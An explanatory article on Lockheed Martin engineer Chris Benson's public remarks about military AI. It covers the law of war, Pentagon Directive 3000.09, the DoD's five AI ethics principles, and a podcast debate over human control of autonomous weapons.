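# Chris Benson on military AI, ethics and autonomous weapons

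## Chris Benson's work and the US rules on military AI

Chris Benson is an engineer at Lockheed Martin, a US defense contractor that builds weapons, and co-hosts the podcast *Practical AI* with the data scientist Daniel Whitenack. While working at Lockheed Martin, he has spoken publicly about how armed forces should use AI. He draws on the law of war, a Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons, and five ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020. These three sets of rules bind different parties and cover different issues, and only the law of war is international law.

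### Career

Benson says he started in AI in the mid-1990s. According to Changelog's profile *Chris Benson*, he worked on the AI team at the consulting firm Accenture, then moved to Honeywell SPS, a division of the industrial group Honeywell. There he was chief scientist for AI and machine learning and built the company's first dedicated AI team. He then joined Lockheed Martin. The profile, which lists podcast episodes up to October 2024, gives his title there as "Principal Artificial Intelligence Strategist".

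Benson's job title has since changed. During Donald Trump's second term, he introduced himself on Practical AI as "an AI and autonomy engineer at Lockheed Martin" when he interviewed Ben Buchanan, formerly the Biden White House's special adviser on AI. The episode's credits list Benson as "AI / Autonomy Research Engineer". Judging by the titles, this is a different kind of job, since a strategist advises a company on what to do with AI, whereas an autonomy engineer works on systems that act for themselves. It isn't clear from either title which systems Benson works on, or whether any of them carry weapons.

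### Autonomy and the loop

Autonomy is a system's ability to choose and carry out actions without a person directing each one. *AI Principles*, a 2019 report by the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Department of Defense, distinguishes autonomy from AI and notes that only some autonomous systems use AI. For example, a gun that fires at anything approaching above a fixed speed is autonomous but uses hardly any AI. A program that sorts satellite photographs for an analyst may rely heavily on AI and have almost no autonomy.

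An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Arguments about such weapons are usually about what role a person has in "the loop", the cycle in which a system finds a target, decides and acts. A warship gun that shoots down incoming missiles, for example, goes through this cycle.

With a human in the loop, the gun's radar picks up a missile and the gun takes aim, but it fires only when a sailor gives the order, and each missile needs a new order. With a human on the loop, the gun fires by itself at whatever fits its settings, while the sailor watches a screen and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the gun fires by itself, and either nobody supervises it or nobody could step in before the shot. The hardware may be the same in all three cases.

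The department uses different terms. In the definitions that DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This category includes "fire and forget" homing missiles, because a person chooses their targets even though nobody steers them after launch. An operator-supervised weapon selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can override it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous and "on the loop" with operator-supervised.

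The department counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous weapon systems, so a ship's autonomous gun stays in that category even if a sailor can stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that there is no international definition of such systems. Two people who disagree about banning autonomous weapons may therefore have different weapons in mind.

### The law of war

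The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, binds the United States and everyone who fights for it. It comes from treaties the country has accepted, such as the 1949 Geneva Conventions, and from customary international law, which is what states consistently do out of a sense of legal obligation. The Defense Department explains how it interprets these rules in its Law of War Manual.

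Five ideas underlie the detailed rules:

- military necessity, which permits the force needed to defeat the enemy
- humanity, which forbids suffering beyond that
- distinction, which requires fighters to tell military targets from civilians
- proportionality, which rules out attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive next to the military gain
- honor, which demands a measure of fairness between enemies

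(Apart from the number, these have nothing to do with the department's five AI principles.)

This body of law determines whether a weapon or an attack is lawful, and it applies to new technology as well as old. The Defense Innovation Board explains that if the department put AI into a weapon, lawyers would review it against existing requirements, such as the rule that a weapon must not be inherently indiscriminate. Commanders must decide in good faith on the information they have at the time and take feasible precautions to protect civilians. None of the five ideas specifies whether a person or a machine makes the final selection of a target, so a ship's gun that cannot tell a missile from an airliner has a problem with distinction in either case.

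### Directive 3000.09

The directive covers an earlier stage, setting out how the department must design, test, approve and use weapons with autonomous functions. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012. It binds only the department. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) lists the bodies it applies to, from the Secretary's office and the military services to "all other organizational entities within the DoD", and the list does not include contractors. The directive affects a company such as Lockheed Martin indirectly, by limiting what the department may buy and field.

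The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) also left out cyber operations, unarmed drones and mines, among other things. The policy does not cover early laboratory research either, as Michael Horowitz, then the department's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in January 2023.

The directive's best-known clause, in place since 2012, requires that commanders and operators be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop for every strike, since the same directive defines weapons that engage targets without further operator input and sets out how the department may field them.

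In the example of the ship's gun, a captain might know the gun's limits, check that no friendly aircraft are near, and set it to automatic for the ten minutes of an attack. The captain has then exercised judgment over the use of force, though nobody approved the individual shots. The text gives little help in deciding whether that level of judgment is "appropriate". Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

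According to Lawfare, many people inside and outside the department nonetheless believe, mistakenly, that the directive bans some weapons. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes Horowitz as saying that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive instead sets procedures. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) writes that these are meant to ensure that weapons work as intended, operate within geographic limits, allow for termination and withstand manipulation by an adversary. Some weapons also need a review by senior officials. As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through this review, according to Congressional Research Service figures cited by Lawfare.

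The department reissued the directive on January 25, 2023. Horowitz called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and attributed the timing to a rule that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. The new version set up a working group on autonomous weapons and added language on bias from the department's AI principles. Emmons notes that the criteria for approving a weapon did not change. Garamone (2023) adds in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that anyone who authorizes or operates these weapons must still follow the law of war.

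A larger revision may be coming. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. That slightly overstates the change, given the ten-year rule, but yearly reviews would be much more frequent.

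Gallego objected within a week. He worried that a hurried rewrite would weaken testing and so lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths, and that an adversary might deliberately trigger such an incident to make the United States lose its bases abroad.

The 90-day deadline passed on September 3, 2026. According to Tan, the update was still pending in late July, and it is not clear whether the department has issued one since. The January 2023 text is the latest version that can be confirmed. Meanwhile, the weapons programs have moved ahead. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum that sets October 1, 2027 as the date the command will start operating.

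Congress could also write parts of the directive into law, so that a defense secretary could not change them alone. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that repeats the "appropriate levels" wording and, Liang reports, tries to specify what it means. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or shut it down, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The bill would not require a human in the loop for each attack. The House committee's version left more to the department, and when Liang wrote in the summer, it was uncertain whether the Senate language would pass.

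### The five principles

The directive covers weapons whether or not they use AI. The department's five principles address how it should build and use any AI system, including software that schedules truck repairs and software that finds targets.

They began with the Defense Innovation Board, which spent 15 months on the question. It heard from more than 100 experts, took in almost 200 pages of public comments and tried out its ideas in a classified "red team" session, where participants look for weaknesses. The board published its proposal in October 2019. It could only advise, and left the decision to the department, which announced formal adoption on February 24, 2020. Fortune's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020), an Associated Press report, gave systems that scan aerial imagery for targets as an example of what the principles would cover. In the adopted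 version they come to this:

- **Responsible:** personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant personnel understand the technology adequately, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- **Reliable:** each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
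- **Governable:** the department designs AI to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and keeps the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* called the official list "just about identical" to the board's. That description is fair for the headings but less so for the wording underneath. For the "equitable" principle, the board had proposed that the department "should" take steps to "avoid" unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people. The department wrote that it "will" take steps to "minimize" unintended bias in AI capabilities, which is a firmer commitment to a more modest goal. It also dropped the reference to harming people, which widens the principle to any unintended bias but removes the stated reason for caring about it.

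For the "governable" principle, the board had asked for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of systems showing "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The adopted text keeps disengagement and deactivation but no longer specifies that they may be human or automated. It also drops the word "escalatory". Escalation, where a machine starts or widens a fight that nobody ordered, was the danger most particular to military use, and the text now covers it only under unintended behavior in general. The department made a smaller cut to the "responsible" principle. The board wanted people to answer for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as their use, but the department left out "outcomes".

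The principles are department policy, and their legal force is the weakest of the three sets of rules. The 2019 defense authorization act required the department to develop ethical policies for AI, but did not dictate these five principles. Soon after their adoption, the law firm Morrison Foerster nevertheless cited the act in *Department of Defense Adopts AI Ethical Principles* (2020) to argue that they were "mandated by statute". The firm is more persuasive when it says that a contractor that wants to sell AI to the department, as Lockheed Martin did, had better build the principles into its designs.

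It is unclear whether the principles still stand in late 2026. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed them under the Biden administration, and there is no known order rescinding them, but Defense One (2026) found them "conspicuously absent" from the AI strategy that Hegseth issued in January. The department's announcement of their adoption is now in a "historical collection" on its website, with a warning that the contents may be outdated. That label is weak evidence that the principles have lapsed, since the announcement of the 2023 directive carries it too.

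The June 2026 memorandum is better evidence of where policy has moved. It doesn't mention the five principles, but it keeps some of their substance. AI must be reliable and "controllable", which means that people can monitor a system and take corrective action, and commanders remain accountable for meeting their legal obligations. The memorandum keeps the least of the "equitable" principle. It forbids AI that embeds "ideological bias", which is a different concern from a targeting system that makes more mistakes about one group of people than another. It also orders the department to bring all its relevant policies into line with the new approach, so the 2020 principles could still be rewritten or withdrawn.

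## Applying the Pentagon's AI principles inside a company

Benson discussed military AI ethics on his podcast in 2020. In January he interviewed Greg Allen, chief of strategy and communications at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Department of Defense had set up in 2018 to bring existing AI technology into military use. In July he and Whitenack talked about how a company's engineers can apply a list of principles in their daily work.

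### Allen on lethal force

The five principles were still recommendations from the Defense Innovation Board at the time of the Practical AI interview *How the U.S. military thinks about AI*. Benson told listeners at the start that Lockheed Martin and Allen's center did some work together, and the conversation was friendly throughout.

Allen mentioned that Chinese manufacturers were advertising weapons with full combat autonomy, and Benson asked about the American policy on AI in "lethal force scenarios". Allen cited the law of war and noted that people who break it can face a court-martial. He then cited Directive 3000.09 and said that neither Russia nor China had anything comparable. He didn't explain what the directive requires of commanders or whether it lets a weapon choose its own targets, and neither host pressed him.

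His summary of the law was loose on proportionality, which he illustrated with someone who answers a slap in the face with a nuclear weapon. The legal rule is about harm to civilians, not the size of the provocation. Even a small bomb can break it if it hits a crowded market, and a very large attack doesn't necessarily break it.

Allen was more careful about how the AI principles relate to the law of war. He said that the law determines when force is right. The principles are based on the assumption that people intend to obey that law, and they address how those people can be confident that their technology will do what they intend.

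He compared this to running an airline. Selling tickets for passenger flights is ethical today, but it would not have been in 1903, when the Wright brothers first flew, because nobody had an aircraft safe enough for passengers or knew how to show that one was. Allen added that nobody should fly an aircraft at 80,000 feet if it is rated for 40,000. In the same way, he wanted the department to use an AI system only for jobs it had tested the system for, and to train operators to recognize those jobs.

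The distinction is useful because the two kinds of failure need different remedies. Better software won't stop a commander from ordering an unlawful strike, nor will the commander's good intentions keep a program from mistaking a bus for a troop carrier. But the principles don't all fall on Allen's side of the distinction. "Responsible" is partly about who answers for a system, which testing can't settle. His answer also doesn't obviously address the objection that a machine should not decide to kill anyone, however accurate it is.

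### The F-16 ground-collision system

Allen wanted to show that the department already knew how to make complicated machines reliable when lives depend on them. He gave the example of a system in American fighter aircraft that protects pilots who black out during hard turns. According to Allen, it detects the blackout, flies the aircraft straight and level until the pilot wakes up, and then hands back control.

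The system, called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), is real and has saved lives, but it works differently. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Demonstration of how the Auto GCAS works*, it continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with stored terrain data. When the predicted path touches the ground, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity) until it is clear. The pilot can cancel the maneuver at any time.

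An impending crash triggers the system, whatever state the pilot is in. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, it therefore also protects pilots who are merely distracted or overloaded.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times to recover. Around the third call, the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took over and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

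Benson told Allen that on the F-16 this was "actually a Lockheed Martin system", and that he often talked about it with people. Lockheed says its Skunk Works division developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, drawing on nearly three decades of research.

Allen's mistake matters because the real design better explains why the system is reliable. Its engineers needed to work out whether a path would hit the ground rather than whether a person was conscious. A computer can calculate the path, and a test team can check the result.

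Hobbs and colleagues call this kind of design "run time assurance". A fairly simple monitor watches a more complicated controller, which may be a pilot or a neural network, and steps in only when the controller is about to break a stated limit. Engineers can verify the monitor without fully understanding the controller, which makes the approach attractive for AI.

But engineers have to be able to write the limit as a formula. If two aircraft in formation must stay at least 30 meters apart, the distance between them in meters, minus 30, must never fall below zero. The monitor also has to act early, because an aircraft that is 31 meters away and closing fast may not be able to turn away in time.

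It is hard to think of a comparable number for the rule of distinction. No terrain database shows whether a man on a roof is a sniper or a roofer, and a sniper may be trying to look like a roofer. Allen himself pointed out that military technology faces adversaries who want it to fail. Auto GCAS is good evidence that the department can field a reliable automatic system, but weaker evidence that it could field a reliable one that picks targets.

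### Benson's method

In the July episode of Practical AI, "Practical AI Ethics", Benson said that he led AI ethics at Lockheed Martin. He said the show was not specifically about Lockheed and that he would mention only what its communications department had approved for release. He thought the company was further along than most, but gave no details that would let a listener check. The episode is therefore good evidence of what Benson recommends, but not of what Lockheed did.

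Benson's method starts with people from every function of the organization, such as product teams, lawyers and human resources staff. They review how the organization uses AI and expects to use it, and ask what they would feel right about doing with customers and employees. They then settle on a few words based on these cases and define them. They can borrow words from others, but he warned that a borrowed word means little until an organization ties it to its own way of working. Even "fairness" may mean slightly different things at Google and Microsoft.

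The next step is to map each principle to the policies the organization already has. Whitenack gave the example of a hiring company that cares about gender and racial fairness. Such a company probably already has a rule against discrimination, and Benson would start there. He didn't take the example through the remaining steps, but it can be extended. The old rule might cover what a manager may ask in an interview but not which data the company may use to train a program that ranks applicants. The company could fill that gap by requiring staff to compare how the program ranks equally qualified men and women before anyone uses it.

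The company then needs a way to check whether its teams follow the rule (compliance) and a procedure for when things go wrong (governance). Finally, it has to build these into the tools and routines its engineers use every day. For example, the hiring company could set its release software to block any ranking program without a test result. Benson wanted this to work for people who are not experts in AI ethics. He expected some difficulty with tools bought from vendors, because a company can use only the features the vendor offers.

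Whitenack described records that show which data trained a model and which model made a given prediction, then admitted that the word "governance" makes developers think of delay. Benson responded by distinguishing compliance from governance. He said most of what Whitenack had described was compliance, meaning knowing during the work that it matches the organization's values. He thought software could automate much of it, so it need not slow people down.

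Benson used "governance" to mean going back after an unexpected result, working out what went wrong and fixing it. The word usually covers the whole system of rules and oversight, but his narrower meaning is useful in practice because a company can keep excellent records without making anyone responsible for reading them after an accident.

### The kangaroo

Whitenack also gave the episode's best-known example, in which a company develops a self-driving car in Sweden and exports it to Australia. The car immediately encounters a kangaroo, runs off the road and kills its passengers. Whitenack blamed the data, because the company hadn't thought about what its training set left out.

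Benson applied the Pentagon's principles, which he said he worked with a lot, to the accident. He said it violated at least "responsible" and "reliable", and he used "traceable" to cover finding out why the car failed. He didn't go through the principles' wording, but his reading mostly matches the adopted text.

The "reliable" principle requires well-defined uses and testing within them. If the company declared the car fit for Australian roads without testing it there, it broke that principle. If it declared the car fit only for Swedish roads and a sales manager shipped it to Australia anyway, the failure falls more under "responsible", which covers people's judgment in deploying a system. "Traceable" records would let investigators search the training data and see that it contained no kangaroos.

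He could have added "governable", the principle that systems should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences. A car that slowed down for anything it couldn't identify might have saved its passengers even if it had never been trained to recognize kangaroos.

The crash is an easy example in one respect, because the company, the passengers and the Australian authorities would all call it a failure. The principles therefore only have to help people find the cause. Benson said in the same discussion that "better" means "Outcomes that you expect", and that definition works well enough for the car.

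### The satellite

It works less well when people disagree about the outcome. Whitenack had described a tension between using data to improve a service and respecting people's privacy. Benson answered with the example of an intelligent satellite built to gather as much intelligence as possible over a foreign country. Privacy is not a value in that case, he said, and "performance wins every time". At a company such as Google, Microsoft or Amazon, privacy would take priority, because customers would object and the damage to the business could be devastating, "particularly if you get caught".

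Benson used the contrast to show that an organization's principles, and the order it puts them in, make a difference. He is right about how organizations behave. For example, a spy agency could not keep spying if it gave everyone below its satellites a right to privacy.

Benson's approach has a serious gap as a test of whether conduct is ethical. In both cases he looked at what the organization is for and what its customers will accept. The people under the satellite are neither customers nor employees, so they have no representative in the group that chooses the principles, even if that group includes every department of the organization.

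The method checks whether an organization's conduct matches its declared values, even if those values are bad. Early in the episode, Whitenack mentioned governments that use facial recognition to discriminate against certain groups. An agency with that aim could gather its departments, write down its principles, map them to policy and audit its software without difficulty. Even the Pentagon's "equitable" principle would not clearly prohibit this, since it covers only unintended bias.

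Benson later said that AI affects most people in the world and that they "have a right to have a voice in it", and he urged practitioners to explain the issues to the public. This partly answers the objection, but he gave outsiders no role in the procedure itself, where they might have changed a principle or stopped a project.

Allen's distinction offers another defense. If law outside the organization settles what is right, a company's method only has to make sure that its technology obeys that law. This is plausible for attacks in wartime, because the law of war has detailed rules about them, but it gives much less protection to a foreigner whom a satellite photographs in peacetime.

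### Mittelstadt's objection

Whitenack raised a sharper criticism from the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt's 2019 paper, *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. Mittelstadt compares AI development with medicine, where broad principles have a better record of guiding practice. He argues that medicine has four supports that AI lacks: common aims and fiduciary duties, a professional history with its own norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability.

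Doctors have a fiduciary duty to their patients, which means they must put their patients' interests first. Mittelstadt argues that AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, so users cannot trust developers to act in their best interests when putting ethical principles into practice. The problem is worse with the satellite, because its makers serve a customer whose purpose directly conflicts with the interests of the people it watches.

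Benson had already accepted part of this earlier in the episode, when he said that an organization that has finished its principles has "basically just gotten to the starting line". Most of his method is meant to supply Mittelstadt's third support, a way to get from principles to practice. However, Benson described no project that the method had changed or stopped, and no way for a company to tell whether it was working.

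The method does less to hold people accountable. Allen said that an officer who breaks the law of war can face a court-martial, but an engineer who ignores a company's AI principles mostly faces whatever consequences the company chooses. Benson's governance step is an internal inquiry, and the company running it may have good commercial reasons to avoid finding problems.

Whitenack raised one remedy, licensing AI practitioners as states license doctors and pilots, though he admitted that the idea scared him a little. Benson replied that AI was still in its early days and that national, local and international law was "trailing far behind" the technology. He said licensing might be part of the answer, or some other arrangement might work.

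This reply is fair but limited, and it weakens the defense based on Allen's distinction. A company can leave questions of right and wrong to the law only where there is enough law, and Benson thought that for AI there mostly wasn't.

### The Pentagon's own progress

The Department of Defense has since tried something like Benson's method on a far larger scale. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, the department followed its five principles with six "Responsible AI" tenets in 2021. In 2022 it drew up 64 lines of effort, partly to build tools and processes for applying the principles at each stage of a system's life. By February 2026 it had 378 reported uses of AI to apply the principles to.

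NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on ten projects. Most of the officials had taken "at least initial steps" to follow the tenets. But four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The division that helps the rest of the department with Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts.

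Ten projects out of 378 are too few to show how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Still, the answers suggest that more than six years after the department adopted its principles, they had not reliably reached the people writing requirements, which is roughly where Benson expected difficulty.

The department has also changed what it means by Responsible AI. Its January 2026 strategy covered the subject under a heading that Defense One quotes as "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". GAO summarizes the new meaning as using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Usage policies are an AI supplier's terms for what customers may not do with its product. A supplier that took Benson's advice, chose its own principles and wrote them into such terms could now lose business with the department because of them.

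## The 2025 debate on human control and autonomous weapons

In 2020 Benson talked mainly about how to make AI dependable, but five years later he debated whether armed forces should give weapons autonomy at all. Practical AI released *AI hot takes and debates* (2025) on June 27. It was the podcast's first staged debate, and Benson had suggested the topic.

The motion, as Whitenack put it on Practical AI, was that autonomy in weapons or other military uses is "an overall positive thing" for the world, for safety and for resolving conflict. Whitenack defended it and gave Benson the opposing side because Benson was closer to the subject. Benson told listeners that this was "an assignment" and that he wasn't speaking for Lockheed Martin, so his arguments against autonomous weapons don't necessarily reflect his own views.

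### The two papers

Benson had found two opposing papers through Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who founded the center where Greg Allen worked. The hosts borrowed arguments from the papers but didn't go through them in detail.

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law and security at the University of Copenhagen, defends autonomous weapons in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He sorts the objections into two kinds. Some critics hold that killing by machine is wrong in itself, whatever the results. They argue that a machine has no morality, cannot suffer over what it has done, risks nothing, and treats its victim as an object. Heller answers that much of this is also true of weapons that armed forces have used for decades with little protest. The crew of a bomber at 25,000 feet doesn't see the people below, and the Mark 46 torpedo,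 in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within its range.

Other critics expect autonomous weapons to break the law of war more often than soldiers do. Heller would require a weapon to obey the law at least as well as human soldiers, who often obey it badly. He thinks machines will eventually manage this, partly because much of the law depends on visible signs such as a uniform or raised hands. He also cites decades of research on poor human judgment. In one study, trained naval officers assessed approaching aircraft in six 18-minute simulations. They favored evidence that fitted their conclusions, and the experienced officers showed the same biases as the trainees.

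He concedes that machines will struggle to judge how much military advantage an attack brings, which the rule of proportionality requires. The objection he finds most persuasive is that democracies will go to war more readily if they lose fewer soldiers. He adds that weapons that kill fewer foreign civilians would have the same effect.

This concession bears directly on the motion, because if wars become cleaner but more frequent, the overall effect could still be bad. Heller regards this as a problem with modern weapons in general, but it was probably the best argument for Benson's side, and neither host raised it.

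*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), by Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, is a reply to Heller. Schwarz is a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, and Renic lectures in ethics at the University of New South Wales. They deny that critics of autonomous weapons idealize soldiers. They argue that the law of war assumes a human agent, who is flawed but can understand what it means to kill someone.

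Schwarz and Renic also accuse Heller of comparing real soldiers with an ideal machine. His evidence for machine vision includes a company's figure of 94.78% accuracy at sorting photographs of consumer goods. Another figure, of nearly 95%, comes from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls. They are right that neither figure is much evidence of how machine vision would perform on a battlefield, where people hide and the smoke may be thick. Their own evidence that software is poor at recognizing human actions is dated, because it comes from studies published in 2020 and 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since.

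Heller (2025) answered them the same month in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He agrees that states must not rely on companies' claims. He still compares autonomous weapons with soldiers, but he puts the burden of proof on any state that wants to use one. The state must show that the weapon does at least as well as soldiers in the particular combat situation. He thinks weapons may meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but may take decades to meet it in close fighting in dense cities, or never do so.

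### The armed child

Whitenack opened with Heller's claim that soldiers are biased, emotional and prone to error. He argued that if a machine follows the law of war better than they do, it will do less harm. Benson replied that people value the ability to make moral judgments in combat. He imagined a soldier who sees a child with a weapon and thinks, "I'm not comfortable doing that."

The example is stronger than Benson made it sound. Heller notes that the law of war does not forbid attacking a child who is directly taking part in the fighting, so a machine could shoot this child without breaking the law. Whitenack was measuring harm by compliance with the law, which does not count the soldier's restraint as a benefit.

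Heller discusses a similar case from Human Rights Watch, in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. He thinks a machine could recognize most toy guns and could understand the mother if she shouted about toys. He concedes that a human would understand the scene better if the guns looked real and her words didn't help. But the soldier in this case holds fire because he realizes the children are harmless, whereas Benson's soldier holds fire even though the child may kill him. Better machine perception would therefore help only in the Human Rights Watch case.

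Heller answers the second case by arguing that compassion saves few people and can get people killed. He cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and compassion does little to protect a civilian whom a soldier has mistaken for a fighter. He also retells a story from Anzio in the Second World War, where British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather and chose to scare him off rather than shoot him. Their sergeant was annoyed because the man could now tell his friends where the British trenches were.

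An army could also program a weapon never to fire at anyone who looks like a child. The weapon might then hold fire more reliably than frightened soldiers do, although an enemy who learned of the rule could send children to fight. The disagreement is about engineering if such a rule would satisfy Benson's side, but performance figures can't settle it if what matters to them is that a person was free to refuse to fire.

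On present evidence, Benson has the slightly better case. Whitenack would have the better one if machines did save many civilians, but a soldier is most likely to meet an armed child in a town or village, close to the conditions in which Heller himself is least confident about machines.

He was less convincing about airliners. He said most people would not be comfortable flying without a human in control, but admitted he had no particular poll in mind. Even a good poll would only measure how passengers feel about an automatic aircraft, not how safe it is.

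### Who answers for a mistake

Whitenack's second claim was that the people who design an autonomous weapon, program it or authorize its use remain responsible for what it does, because the machine is an instrument.

Benson replied that reducing civilian casualties is not enough. He said soldiers have empathy and sometimes hold back when the rules would let them attack. This would have been a good second answer to Whitenack's first claim, but it doesn't address this one, because a soldier's empathy has no bearing on who should be put on trial after a machine kills the wrong people. Benson had mentioned "accountability gaps" a few minutes earlier, which was the right place to start, but he never explained them.

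Schwarz and Renic suggest a direct answer by asking whether programming a system, when nobody can know exactly what it will attack, is really the same as deciding to kill at the moment of attack. A soldier who fires into a suspected enemy position may not know who is there, but he knows he may be killing someone and can take responsibility for it. When an autonomous weapon kills, the people who could take responsibility may know nothing of that death, and the machine cannot take responsibility.

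In one of Heller's examples, an autonomous weapon confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know it could make this mistake, but the programmer knew from testing. Heller says a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime.

If the programmer didn't know either, nobody intended the deaths or was aware of the risk, so nobody has committed a war crime. Heller accepts that such errors leave a gap in responsibility. Whitenack's claim that responsibility "just remains" with designers or commanders is therefore too strong.

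Heller's best reply is that the same gap exists with human soldiers. A soldier who destroys a Red Cross ambulance because he honestly believes it is a tank has not committed a war crime, even if he was grossly negligent. Heller thinks the real issue is whether machines or soldiers make more of these errors. He adds that an autonomous weapon's digital records could help investigators, and that a commander who kept using the weapon after such a failure would struggle to claim ignorance.

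This is convincing as criminal law, but it leaves out scale. The soldier's mistake is his own, whereas every copy of the weapon may confuse the same uniforms, perhaps on the same afternoon and before anyone has heard of the first deaths. (A software repair can also reach every copy, which is an advantage over retraining soldiers one at a time.)

Schwarz and Renic also mean responsibility "in the broadest sense", which covers more than prosecution. An army could meet part of their objection by naming, before each use, an officer who must account for whatever the weapon does. Whitenack won this exchange on the podcast because Benson didn't contest his point, but the arguments in the papers are much more evenly matched.

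### In the loop and on the loop

Whitenack then questioned whether the only choice was between full automation and none. He described his advice to companies that use AI, for example to process patients' clinical documents. The software compares each new document with those it has handled before, processes the familiar ones itself and sends unfamiliar ones to a person.

On Practical AI, Benson related this to the "loop" terms his industry uses. He said a human in the loop works as a partner with the system, which can make the person almost "superhuman" by supplying the right information at the right time. A human on the loop handles exceptions that the system picks out of a larger set of data. He thought people in his field now tend to look at "in the loop" more often, but warned that war is speeding up, which limits what a person can do.

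His account of "on the loop" is narrower than the usual meaning, general supervision, though he used the term in the usual way later in the episode. If the system chooses which cases a person sees, the person will miss those in which it is confident but wrong. Whitenack's filter might catch a type of vehicle that was new to the software. It would probably miss a fighter dressed as a farmer, because a good disguise resembles something the software already recognizes.

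Another problem is what happens while the person decides. A hospital can leave an odd document in a queue for an hour, and a weapon can hold fire if the attack can wait, but there is no time to consult someone when a ship's gun has to stop an incoming missile.

Whitenack himself raised another difficulty, that pilots who haven't been following what an automated aircraft is doing may need so long to understand an alert that the aircraft crashes first. Heller cites research that supports Whitenack's point, showing that people are much more likely to make errors when they have to switch quickly from an easy task to a demanding one. They also question a machine less as it becomes more reliable, and neither expertise nor warnings eliminate this tendency.

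Sometimes people trust a machine too little. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after ignoring information from their combat system that the aircraft was climbing, not descending.

Speed also strains a human in the loop. Schwarz and Renic cite reporting that a person using Project Maven, an American program that uses AI to find targets, might approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds without breaks. That person has plenty of information but almost no time to doubt it, and so is very different from Benson's superhuman partner. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, also presents generals who trust their dashboards too much as a greater danger than killer drones.

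Heller would abandon human control during combat. He prefers what the engineer M.L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". Before an attack, people would choose a lawful target or class of targets and check that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers could.

This takes the decision away from people under fire, who tend to make it badly. But nobody can certify a weapon for a situation that nobody has thought of. Whitenack's filter would help by letting a weapon attack only in conditions for which people had certified it. In any others, it would hold fire or call for a person. This wouldn't solve the case of the ship's gun facing a missile, which can't wait for a person, but it would cover many attacks that can.

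### Precision and the drone's last seconds

Whitenack's third claim was that autonomy makes weapons more precise and consistent, so a ban on principle could cause more suffering than it prevents. Before arguing against this, Benson gave an example that partly supports it. Citing news reports, he said that in Ukraine a person may fly a drone for most of its mission, but software often guides it for the last couple of seconds to make the hit more precise.

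A July 2024 New York Times report, quoted by Heller, gives some support for this. It describes a Ukrainian quadcopter that locked onto a man and then flew itself, using its camera to track him. The man was the drone maker's chief executive, acting as the target in a demonstration. The report confirms that the technology existed a year before the episode, but it does not show how often Ukrainian crews used it in combat by 2025, so Benson's "often" remains unconfirmed.

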